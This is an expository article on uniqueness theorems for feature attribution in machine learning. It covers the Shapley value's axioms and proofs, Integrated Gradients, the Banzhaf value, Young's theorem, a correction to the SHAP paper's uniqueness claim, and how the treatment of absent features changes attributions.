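# Uniqueness theorems for faithful explanations of neural networks and the disputes over their axioms

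## What a uniqueness theorem about explanations claims

A feature attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its share in that output. For a model that scores loan applications from income, existing debt and length of credit history, the numbers show how far each feature moved one applicant's score. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree about the same output. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no ground truth to compare an attribution with.

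Uniqueness theorems offer another way to choose a method. Such a theorem lists requirements that a good method should meet, called axioms, and states that exactly one method meets them all. Lloyd Shapley proved the best-known one in 1953 for the game theory problem of how players should divide what they earn together. If features replace the players and the model's output replaces the earnings, Shapley's rule becomes an attribution method, the Shapley value.

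### Three explanations of one output

Suppose a model with two features computes f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2. The first term is the effect of x1 alone, and the second is an interaction between x1 and x2. At the input (1, 1) the output is 8. An attribution needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0, so there is a difference of 8 to explain.

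A value function v extends this comparison to every subset of features. In its simplest form, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their input values and all others take their baseline values. For this model:

v(neither) = 0, v(x1) = 2, v(x2) = 0, v(both) = 8.

One rule scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature is removed from the full input. Without x1 the output falls from 8 to 0, and without x2 it falls from 8 to 2, so the scores are 8 and 6. Another rule scores each feature by how much it adds to the output when it alone is added to the baseline, which gives 2 and 0. The Shapley value averages the amount each feature adds over all orders in which the features can be added. If x1 comes first, it adds 2 and x2 then adds 6. If x2 comes first, it adds 0 and x1 then adds 8. The averages are 5 for x1 and 3 for x2.

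All three rules are weighted sums of the changes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) that occur when feature i joins a subset S. Deng and colleagues write a family of methods in this form. Only the weights differ. Each set of weights corresponds to a sensible question about the model, and the model provides no basis for choosing one set over another.

### The basic axioms

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) states the usual axioms formally. Here, A(x, x′, f) denotes the list of scores that a method assigns to model f at input x with baseline x′, and Aᵢ denotes the score of feature i.

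*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the difference in output: Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, x′, f) = f(x) − f(x′). The Shapley value satisfies this, since 5 + 3 = 8. The removal scores sum to 14 because they include the joint effect of 6 twice, and the addition scores sum to 2 because they omit it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, find completeness most clearly desirable when people use the network's output as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, rather than only to pick the top label.

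*Linearity* requires A(x, x′, αf + βg) = αA(x, x′, f) + βA(x, x′, g) for any two models and any weights α and β. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) explains that this suits ensembles, which average the votes of several smaller models. The example model is a weighted sum, 2g + 6h, where g = x1 and h = x1·x2. The Shapley value gives g the scores (1, 0) and h the scores (½, ½), so the weighted sum is 2·(1, 0) + 6·(½, ½) = (5, 3), which matches its scores for the full model. Removal and addition also satisfy linearity. Both give g the scores (1, 0), but removal gives h (1, 1) and addition gives it (0, 0), so their weighted sums are (8, 6) and (2, 0).

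*Dummy* requires Aᵢ = 0 if f never varies with xᵢ, whatever values the other features take. Here f depends on both features, so the axiom does not constrain its scores directly. It does constrain the scores of g, which does not depend on x2, and all three rules give x2 the required score of zero.

*Symmetry* requires Aᵢ = Aⱼ when swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes the output and the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The model f is not symmetric, since f(1, 0) = 2 and f(0, 1) = 0, so its features can have unequal scores. The product h is symmetric, and each rule gives equal scores to h's two features.

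*Implementation invariance* requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attribution. Rewriting f as 2·x1·(1 + 3·x2) does not change the scores from rules that use only the model's outputs, but it can change the scores from methods that pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, apply the Shapley value layer by layer to the product of three features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, the scores are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, they are ½, ¼ and ¼. Applying the Shapley value to the whole function gives each feature ⅓.

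These axioms allow only one answer in the example. Dummy and completeness fix the attributions for g at (1, 0), symmetry and completeness fix those for h at (½, ½), and linearity combines them into (5, 3). The general proof extends this decomposition to any number of features.

### The parts of a characterisation

Mathematicians call a theorem of this kind a characterisation. It states that, for a stated set of models and within a stated class of methods, exactly one method satisfies the axioms. This combines two claims that need separate proofs. Existence means that some method in the class satisfies all the axioms at once. The usual proof checks a formula against each axiom. Uniqueness means that no other method in the class satisfies them all.

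Careful treatments also prove that the axioms are independent, meaning that none follows from the rest. The standard proof gives, for each axiom, a rule that violates it but satisfies all the others. For the Shapley value, simple rules are enough. All the rules below also satisfy implementation invariance.

| Rule | x1, x2 | Completeness | Linearity | Dummy | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 8, 6 | no | yes | yes | yes |
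| Divide equally among features that are not dummies | 4, 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Divide equally among all features | 4, 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Add features in a fixed order, x1 first | 2, 6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley value | 5, 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

People who cite a uniqueness theorem tend to quote its axioms but forget the set of models and the class of methods it covers, and changing either one can change the result.

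Shapley's theorem is about value functions, where a feature is either present or absent. A neural network also accepts every value in between, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that in this continuous setting infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. For instance, squaring x1 in the joint term changes the example model from 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2 to 2·x1 + 6·x1²·x2. Its outputs at the four combinations of 0 and 1 stay the same, so the Shapley value is still 5 for x1 and 3 for x2. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, instead adds up the model's slope in each feature along the straight line from baseline to input. On that line both features equal t, the slopes are 2 + 12t² for x1 and 6t² for x2, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 6 and 2. (In the original model the slopes are 2 + 6t and 6t, and the two methods agree on 5 and 3.) Both methods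 satisfy all four axioms. Symmetry no longer requires an even split of the joint term, because swapping the features' values can change x1²·x2, though not at the combinations of 0 and 1.

Which of the two methods is the unique answer depends on the class of methods considered. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider methods that integrate the slope along a single path on which no feature reverses direction. All of these satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy, but they prove that only Integrated Gradients also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, the requirement that changing a feature's units or zero point does not change the scores. If the class also includes averages over several paths, the Shapley value qualifies as well, because it averages over the n! paths that switch the n features from baseline to input one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded this in their original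 paper. If the class contains only methods that use the model's outputs with each feature set to either its baseline or its input value, Integrated Gradients is excluded and the Shapley value is the unique answer. The same axioms therefore give the same model scores of 6 and 2 in one class and 5 and 3 in another.

Changing the axioms has the most visible effect. An exact Shapley value needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features, which is infeasible for large n. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an axiom that at most 2n + 2 subsets may influence the scores. It keeps completeness and dummy, and replaces linearity and symmetry with two conditions that the Shapley value also meets. One of these requires joint effects to be split evenly in models whose features interact only in pairs. For four or more features, exactly one rule satisfies all five axioms.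 It averages each feature's removal and addition scores, then divides the remainder equally among the features for which at least one of those scores is not zero.

On the running example, this rule gives (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and (6 + 0)/2 = 3, the same as the Shapley value. The two differ on a model such as x1·x2·x3 + x4, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zeros. The Shapley value is ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 1, while the ESENSC rule gives ⅜, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅞, which takes an eighth away from x4 even though x4 interacts with no other feature. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the uniqueness claim fails with exactly three features. In that case 2n + 2 and 2ⁿ both equal 8, so the economy axiom restricts nothing and the Shapley value also satisfies all five axioms.

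### Three senses of "faithful"

Writers often cite a uniqueness theorem as a reason to think an explanation method is faithful, meaning true to what the model does. But they use "faithful" in several different senses.

In the axiomatic sense, an explanation is faithful if the method that produced it satisfies the right axioms. Deng and colleagues use the word this way when they call the Shapley value the unique solution to a set of faithfulness principles and treat this uniqueness as strong support for it. In this sense, anyone who accepts the axioms can call the scores 5 and 3 faithful without measuring anything further.

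An attribution can also be judged by how well it approximates the model. Read as a simple additive model, it predicts that removing some features lowers the output by the sum of their scores. A common measure of its error is infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) writes as the expected value of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])², where φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input. If I is equally likely to remove x1, x2 or both, and the true drops are 8, 6 and 8, the Shapley value predicts 5, 3 and 8, a mean squared error of 6. The scores 6 and 4 predict 6, 4 and 10, a mean squared error of 4, although they violate completeness. Which scores fit best depends on which subsets are counted and how heavily. The Shapley value is also a best fit, but under a particular weighting. In the regression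 that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes, the fit has to be exact at the baseline and at the full input.

In the predictive sense, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) defend in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, an explanation is faithful if an observer who has read it can better anticipate the model's outputs for similar inputs. They measure the gain as the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Their experiments concern language models that explain their answers in words, but the test can also be applied to attributions. Someone who reads x2's score of 3 as the amount the model's output would drop without x2 will expect an output of 5, but the model gives 2. The Shapley scores also can't distinguish the original model from the version with x1 squared. Both models get scores of 5 and 3, but at the input (0.5, 1)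 the first outputs 4 and the second 2.5.

Shanklin and colleagues show why this matters with the example of an applicant refused credit. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while a past delinquency raises it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists the two main reasons for refusal would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. Ranking by removal scores can also mislead. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one alone changes nothing, so both get zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared requirement whose details have to be set by the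 intended use, which seems right for these cases.

Axioms, approximation and prediction all concern the model's outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) instead ask for an explanation whose steps match the network's internal steps. An implementation-invariant method cannot provide that in general, because it gives the same answer for two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways.

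### Axioms as premises

A uniqueness theorem shows what follows from its axioms, but the reasons for accepting them have to come from the purpose of the explanation, and those reasons are open to dispute. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four Shapley axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic set-up does not suit its proposed uses. Even Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who prove several characterisations of Integrated Gradients, think it unlikely that any single method is best, and use the less common axioms as a guide to where Integrated Gradients is preferable.

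A lender who thinks the refusal notice should have named credit history and credit use is rejecting the Shapley value's answer, and so must reject at least one of the premises that imply it. Ranking the factors by removal scores would put those two first, but it would violate completeness, because the four scores add up to 13.5 and the total to explain is 9.5.

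## How the Shapley value is proved unique

Shapley's uniqueness proof makes clear what each axiom contributes. It splits a value function into very simple pieces, shows that the axioms allow only one way to score each piece, and adds up the scores.

Shapley's own list of axioms was shorter than the modern one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* gives three. The first says that if features outside a set T never change the output, the scores of T's members must sum to v(T). This covers completeness, where T contains every feature, and dummy, because leaving a dummy out of T does not change the total. The second says that renaming the features only renames the scores, and the third is additivity. Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, was meant to let players evaluate the prospect of having to play a game, rather than to explain models.

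### Splitting a value function into unanimity games

Subtract the baseline output first, so that v is 0 when no feature is present. For a non-empty set of features T, the unanimity game u_T is the value function worth 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. It behaves like an AND gate whose inputs are the features in T. Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games,

v = Σ_T λ_T·u_T,

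and only one set of weights works.

To find the weights, start with the smallest sets. When only x1 is present, u₁ is the only unanimity game that is not zero, so λ₁ has to equal v(x1). When x1 and x2 are both present, u₁, u₂ and u₁₂ are all worth 1, so λ₁₂ has to equal v(x1, x2) − λ₁ − λ₂. Larger sets work the same way: each weight is the value of its set minus the weights of all the smaller sets inside it. There is no freedom at any step. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, derive the closed form from the inclusion-exclusion principle:

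λ_T = Σ_{S⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} v(S).

These weights are the Möbius coefficients, or Harsanyi dividends. Each one measures what the features in T produce together beyond what smaller groups of them produce.

In the running example, λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 0 and λ₁₂ = 8 − 2 − 0 = 6. These are the coefficients in the formula 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2 because the features only take the values 0 and 1 here. For a neural network, the coefficients can't be read from a formula like this.

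Gevaert and Saeys use a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 have values 1, 2 and 4 on their own. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have values 3, 5 and 7, and all three players together have value 8. The formula reduces these seven numbers to four non-zero coefficients: 1, 2 and 4 for the single players, and 1 for the pair {2, 3}, the only players who interact.

### The only possible scores

Now take a single piece, λ_T·u_T. Features outside T never affect it, so dummy gives them zero. Completeness then requires the features in T to share exactly λ_T. Any two features in T play the same role, because the piece is worth nothing if either is absent, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Each must get λ_T/|T|. Linearity adds the pieces back together:

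φᵢ(v) = Σ_{T containing i} λ_T/|T|.

In the example, the scores are (2, 0) + (3, 3) = (5, 3), as before. In the three-player game, players 2 and 3 split their joint contribution of 1 equally, so the scores are 1, 2.5 and 4.5.

Additivity is enough for the last step. The lecture notes *Shapley* (Casajus, 2012) apply the other axioms to λ_T·u_T with the weight λ_T included, so the proof never moves a constant outside the score.

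*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for value functions built from v itself, by keeping some features permanently absent and then adding and subtracting the results. In the example, keeping x2 absent leaves 2·u₁, and subtracting that from v leaves 6·u₁₂. Both pieces in the proof therefore come from the model under study. This largely answers the possible objection that someone who wants to explain a single model has no reason to accept axioms about unrelated AND gates.

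The proof can still fail if the set of models is too small. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's axioms do not single out one rule on strictly monotone games, where adding any player always raises the value. In such games no player is a dummy, so the dummy axiom has no effect, and dividing the total equally among all players also satisfies every axiom.

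### Existence

It remains to check that some rule does satisfy the axioms. The candidate is the average marginal contribution,

φᵢ(v) = Σ_{S not containing i} [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The factor in front is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Completeness holds because, in any one order, each feature contributes the change in value when it joins, and these changes sum to v with every feature present. A dummy feature contributes zero in every order. Linearity holds because a feature's marginal contribution to a weighted sum of value functions is the same weighted sum of its marginal contributions to each function. To prove symmetry, Casajus pairs each order with the one in which features i and j swap places. If i and j are interchangeable, their total contributions over each pair of orders are equal.

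The two formulas agree because, in u_T, a feature in T contributes 1 only if it arrives after all the other members of T, which happens in 1/|T| of the orders.

### What each axiom rules out

Dropping one of the axioms allows other rules for scoring the pieces. The table shows how several rules score the two pieces in the example. The Banzhaf value comes from Gevaert and Saeys, and the other four alternatives to the Shapley value come from Casajus.

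| Rule | Axiom it violates | Scores for 2·u₁ | Scores for 6·u₁₂ | Scores for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | none | 2, 0 | 3, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Weighted Shapley value, weights 2 and 1 | symmetry | 2, 0 | 4, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Equal division among all features | dummy | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Equal division among non-dummies | linearity | 2, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Zero for every feature | completeness | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
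| Banzhaf value | completeness (with three or more features) | 2, 0 | 3, 3 | 5, 3 |

The weighted Shapley value assigns every feature a positive weight in advance and divides each Möbius coefficient in proportion to the weights. Equal division among all features gives x2 half of the 2 that x1 produces alone. Equal division among non-dummies matches the Shapley value on both pieces of the model but differs on the full model, where neither feature is a dummy and each gets 4.

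Gevaert and Saeys, drawing on Weber's 1988 work, describe how the axioms narrow the choice step by step. Linearity makes each score a weighted sum of the values v(S). Adding the dummy axiom makes it a weighted sum of marginal contributions. Two further conditions make the weights probabilities. A feature that adds the same amount to every subset must score that amount, and no score may be negative if adding features never lowers the output. If renaming the features only renames the scores, the probabilities depend only on the size of the subset. Game theorists call the remaining rules semivalues.

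With two features, a semivalue has one free parameter, the probability p that the other feature is already present. The scores in the example are 2 + 6p for x1 and 6p for x2. Setting p = 1 gives the removal scores, and p = 0 gives the addition scores. Completeness requires the scores to sum to 8, so 2 + 12p = 8 and p = ½.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is the semivalue that gives all subsets equal weight:

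φᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_{S not containing i} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting, where it measures the chance that a member's vote changes the result. With two features it equals the Shapley value, so it also gives 5 and 3 in the example. With three features the two values can differ. For 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, with inputs of 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 4, 2 and 2, which sum to the total to explain, 8. The Banzhaf values are 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which sum to only 6.5.

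Instead of completeness, the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which says that merging two features into one gives the merged feature the sum of their separate scores. Suppose x2 and x3 are neighbouring patches of an image and are merged into one. The merged patch scores 3 under both the Banzhaf and Shapley values. The separate Banzhaf scores of 1.5 each also add up to 3, but the separate Shapley scores of 2 each add up to 4, so merging the patches lowers their total Shapley score by 1.

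Gevaert and Saeys report that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with this property, and unanimity games show why. Merging two members of T turns u_T into a unanimity game with one member fewer, so each member's score must halve every time T grows by one. When T has only one member, that member gets 1, so in general each member gets 1/2^{|T|−1}, where the Shapley value gives 1/|T|. Linearity then fixes the value for all other games, as before. There is therefore also a uniqueness theorem for people who care more about scores staying stable under regrouping than about scores adding up.

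### Young's theorem

Linearity is probably the hardest of Shapley's axioms to defend for explanations, but the Shapley value can be proved unique without it. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) replaced linearity and dummy with one condition, strong monotonicity. It requires that if feature i adds at least as much to every subset under value function v as under value function w, then its score under v must be at least its score under w. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry and strong monotonicity. The journal version, which most later work cites, appeared in 1985.

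The proof needs only a weaker condition, marginality, under which a feature that adds the same amounts in v and w gets the same score in both. Strong monotonicity implies marginality because its comparison holds in both directions when the amounts are equal. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) states the theorem with either condition.

Marginality excludes the rule that divides the total equally among non-dummies. That rule gives x2 a score of 3 in the model 6·x1·x2 and 4 in the model 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2, although the extra term does not change what x2 adds to any subset.

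The uniqueness proof is an induction on the number of non-zero Möbius coefficients, which Casajus gives as a hint to students.

1. If v has no non-zero coefficients, it is zero everywhere. All features are interchangeable and their scores sum to zero, so every score is zero.
2. Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value whenever there are at most k non-zero coefficients, and let v have k + 1. Let R be the set of features that belong to every T with a non-zero coefficient.
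3. If feature i is not in R, at least one piece λ_T·u_T does not involve it. Deleting that piece leaves a value function with k non-zero coefficients and does not change what i adds to any subset. By marginality, i keeps the score it had there, which is its Shapley value. The deleted piece would have added nothing to that either.
4. The features in R belong to every piece, so they are interchangeable. Completeness fixes their total and symmetry divides it equally, which again gives the Shapley value.

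In the example, R contains only x1. To score x2, we delete 2·u₁, which leaves 6·u₁₂. The two features are interchangeable there and get 3 each, so x2 also gets 3 in the full model. Completeness leaves 8 − 3 = 5 for x1, so we have both scores without ever adding the scores of two models.

Young's original proof is slightly more complicated because it covers superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by joining. It starts from a symmetric game and subtracts unanimity games, which keeps the games in the induction superadditive.

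Pintér found another proof that doesn't use unanimity games. It changes the value function until all features are interchangeable, while preserving the marginal contributions of the feature being scored. In the example, x1 adds 2 to the empty set and 8 to x2. A value function worth 2 for either feature alone and 10 for both keeps these contributions and makes the features interchangeable, so each gets 5. For x2, which adds 0 and 6, the new function is worth 0 for either feature alone and 6 for both, so each gets 3. With more than two features, the method needs a chain of such changes. Pintér uses it to show that Young's theorem holds on several restricted classes of games, including the strictly monotone games, on which Shapley's own axioms fail.

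Young's marginality assumption is weaker than Shapley's additivity and dummy axioms, which together imply it. If a feature adds the same amounts in v and w, it is a dummy in v − w and scores zero there, so by additivity its scores in v and w are equal. The converse fails because Casajus gives a rule that satisfies marginality but not additivity. It scores each feature by the square of its value on its own, v({i})², which is 4 and 0 in the example. Young calls marginality "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself". Together with completeness and symmetry, it implies linearity. So a critic who rejects linearity but keeps completeness and symmetry must also reject marginality, and explain why a feature's score should depend on terms that do not change what it adds.

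Some of the usual reasons for strong monotonicity do not carry over from games to models. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* points out that the condition deters players from deliberately underperforming, but a feature such as income has no incentives. For models, the condition has to be justified by comparing one model with another. If a retrained credit model relies more on income in every combination of features, a lower score for income would be misleading.

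### The theorem in the SHAP paper

Young's theorem entered machine learning mainly through Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation). It describes an explanation as a simple additive model,

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ·z′ᵢ,

where each z′ᵢ is 1 or 0 according to whether a simplified feature is on or off. A simplified feature might be a word or a patch of an image. A function h_x turns each on/off pattern back into an input for the real model f, for instance by keeping the patches that are on and replacing the others with an average of their neighbours. The input x has its own pattern x′, which can contain zeros, as when a word does not occur in the text.

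The theorem says that exactly one explanation of this form has three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: g(x′) = f(x). With φ₀ equal to the output when everything is off, this is completeness.
- *Missingness*: if x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that switching on feature i adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, then φᵢ does not decrease. This is strong monotonicity.

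Missingness is much weaker than dummy. It applies only to features that are off in the input. Both features are on in the running example, so missingness places no constraint on their attributions.

Young's theorem also needs symmetry, which the list leaves out. Lundberg and Lee say that this axiom is redundant in this setting and refer to their supplementary material for the argument. They conclude that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) repeats the three-property claim.

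### The 2025 correction

The claim is false. van Batenburg (2025) gives a simple counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The counterexample is a method that switches the features off one at a time in a fixed order and scores each by how much the output drops. In the running example, switching off x1 first lowers the output from 8 to 0, and switching off x2 then changes nothing, so the scores are 8 and 0.

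These scores sum to 8, as local accuracy requires. The rule is also consistent, because each feature's score is one of its marginal contributions and so can't fall if they all stay the same or rise. But the rule violates symmetry. In Van Batenburg's own test case, the output is 0 with both features off, 1 with either one on alone and 3 with both on. The rule scores the features 2 and 1, even though they are interchangeable.

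Any fixed weighted average of the scores from the two possible orders also has all three properties. In the running example, x1 can therefore have any score from 2 to 8 under these properties, with x2 getting the rest. The faulty step in the supplementary proof swaps two features and assumes that their scores swap too, which is already a form of symmetry.

The missing axiom affects arguments that rely on the theorem. Saabas values, an older method for decision trees, satisfy local accuracy but do not average over all orders. *Explainable AI for Trees* infers that they must violate consistency because they differ from SHAP values. That does not follow, because a method with one fixed order also differs from SHAP but is consistent. The conclusion may well be right, since the order in Saabas's method depends on the tree and so can change with the model, but it needs a separate argument.

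Adding symmetry back is not quite enough, because no method can satisfy symmetry, missingness and local accuracy together if symmetry applies to every feature. Suppose x′ = (1, 0), so the second feature is off in the input, and suppose the model outputs 0 with neither feature on, 1 with only one on and 2 with both on. Missingness gives the second feature a score of zero. The two features are interchangeable, so symmetry gives the first a score of zero as well, but local accuracy requires the scores to sum to 1.

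Van Batenburg therefore limits symmetry to active features, the ones that are on in the input, and compares them only within sets of active features. Van Batenburg also restricts the condition in consistency to sets of active features. Lundberg and Lee's condition also covers sets in which inactive features are switched on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those features should not matter. The restricted version is stricter for explanation methods, because a model change has to pass fewer comparisons before the requirement applies.

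The formula printed in the theorem also needed repair. It takes weights meant for adding i to a set S that lacks it, and applies them to sets that already contain i. Van Batenburg tests it on a case with three features, two of them active, where the output rises from 0 to 2. The printed formula gives the active features ½ each, a total of 1. When all features are active it breaks down completely, because the largest set calls for the factorial of −1. With k active features, the corrected formula is

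φᵢ = Σ_{S containing i} [(|S| − 1)!(k − |S|)!/k!] · [f_x(S) − f_x(S \ {i})],

where S ranges over sets of active features and f_x(S) is the output with only S switched on. Inactive features get zero. This is the ordinary Shapley value of the active features, and Lundberg and Lee print the usual formula correctly earlier in the same paper.

Under the corrected theorem, this is the only explanation with local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. The proof turns the model into a game among the active features by subtracting the model's output when all features are off. Van Batenburg shows that local accuracy, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency then become Young's three axioms, and applies Young's theorem. Missingness covers the inactive features, which are not players in that game.

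A related mix-up appears in *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024), which extends the Shapley value to search rankings. Its uniqueness theorem assumes completeness, dummy, symmetry and monotonicity, but the proof cites Shapley's 1953 theorem on the grounds that additivity corresponds to monotonicity. The two conditions are different, since dividing the total equally among all features is additive but not monotonic. The proof needs Young's theorem instead, which makes the dummy axiom unnecessary.

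Van Batenburg's proof also assumes that different on/off patterns always produce different inputs. Some model can then produce any chosen outputs on those inputs, and the proof constructs one that is zero on all other inputs. The theorem therefore concerns all functions on the input space, not only those that a particular network architecture can represent. The assumption can fail for ordinary inputs. If "off" means painting a patch black, switching off an already black patch leaves the image unchanged. Both the original theorem and the corrected one take the function h_x as given, so neither determines what "off" should mean.

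## What the theorem leaves open: how to represent an absent feature

A value function v assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the features, but a neural network produces an output only for complete inputs. For example, a credit model can score an applicant whose income is zero, but not one whose income entry is missing. Anyone applying Shapley's theorem must therefore first decide what v(S) means when S leaves out some features.

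### Three value functions for one model

Let N be the set of all features, x_S the input's values for the features in S, and X a random case from the data distribution D. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three definitions:

- *Conditional expectation*: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average output over the cases in the data that match the input on S.
- *Single baseline*: v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}). Absent features take their values from one chosen baseline x′, as in all the examples so far.
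- *Random baseline*: v(S) = E_{x′∼D}[f(x_S; x′_{N∖S})]. Absent features take their values from a randomly drawn case, whether or not those values fit with x_S.

The resulting scores are called conditional Shapley values, Baseline Shapley and Random Baseline Shapley, though the names vary between papers. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists "observational" as another name for the conditional version, and "marginal" and "interventional" for the random-baseline version.

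In the running example, f = 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half.

| Absent features | v(neither) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2, 2 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5, 3 |
| Baseline at the averages, (½, ½) | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3.25, 2.25 |
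| Random baseline | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 2.5, 1.5 |

Under the conditional definition, v(x1) is 8 because every case with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1. Under the random baseline, x1 stays at 1 but x2 is 0 in half the draws, so v(x1) is 5, the average of 2 and 8.

The scores in each row are the unique Shapley value for that row's value function. Sundararajan and Najmi wrote in their preprint that this variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless", then changed the word to "inapplicable" in the published abstract. "Inapplicable" is fairer, because the theorem is true of every row but gives no reason to choose one row over another.

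Because the Shapley value is linear, the random-baseline scores are the average of the scores for each possible baseline. Here, half the draws give the baseline (0, 0), with scores of 5 and 3, and half give (1, 1), with scores of 0 and 0. If the features are independent, the conditional and random-baseline versions give the same scores, because knowing some features does not change the distribution of the others. If the model is also linear, both versions give the same scores as a single baseline at the feature averages. The choice therefore matters most for nonlinear models with correlated features, as is usual for neural networks.

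*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much Shapley values can vary with the way absent features are represented. Its example model recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version gives 0.028 to sex and 0.472 to lifting, while the random baseline gives 0.05 and 0.45. A third version draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution and gives 0.075 and 0.475. A fourth draws absent features uniformly from all possible values and gives 0.375 to each. Depending on the version used, an auditor could conclude that sex hardly matters or that it matters as much as lifting.

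### How an unused feature gets credit

Sundararajan and Najmi's simplest counterexample is a model that ignores one of its features. The data contain three kinds of case, and ε is a very small probability:

| Probability | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The model outputs y² and never uses x. Its average output is about 2.5, so at the input x = y = 5 there is about 22.5 to explain. The only cases with x = 5 also have y = 5, so the conditional value of x alone is 25, the same as for y alone and for both together. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets the full 22.5, and the other gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature half the credit, about 11.25. Baseline Shapley gives x zero whatever the baseline, because changing x never changes the output.

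This looks like a violation of the dummy axiom, which the Shapley value always satisfies. But Shapley's axiom applies to the value function v rather than the model f. Although x is a dummy in f, adding it to the empty set raises v from 2.5 to 25, so the axiom does not require x to get zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain the paradox this way in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* and add that people care about whether the axiom holds for f.

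Conditional scores can also have a misleading sign. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, f = 100·x + y and the cases (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. At (1, 0), y scores about 16.1. At (1, 1), it scores about −7.9, although raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. The negative score is wrong as a statement about y's effect on the model, but it makes sense as a statement about information, because learning that y is 1 makes it more likely that x is 0, which lowers the expected output.

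The problem also appears with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression from ten features. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, so the other seven features were dummies. Conditional Shapley values still gave credit to these seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

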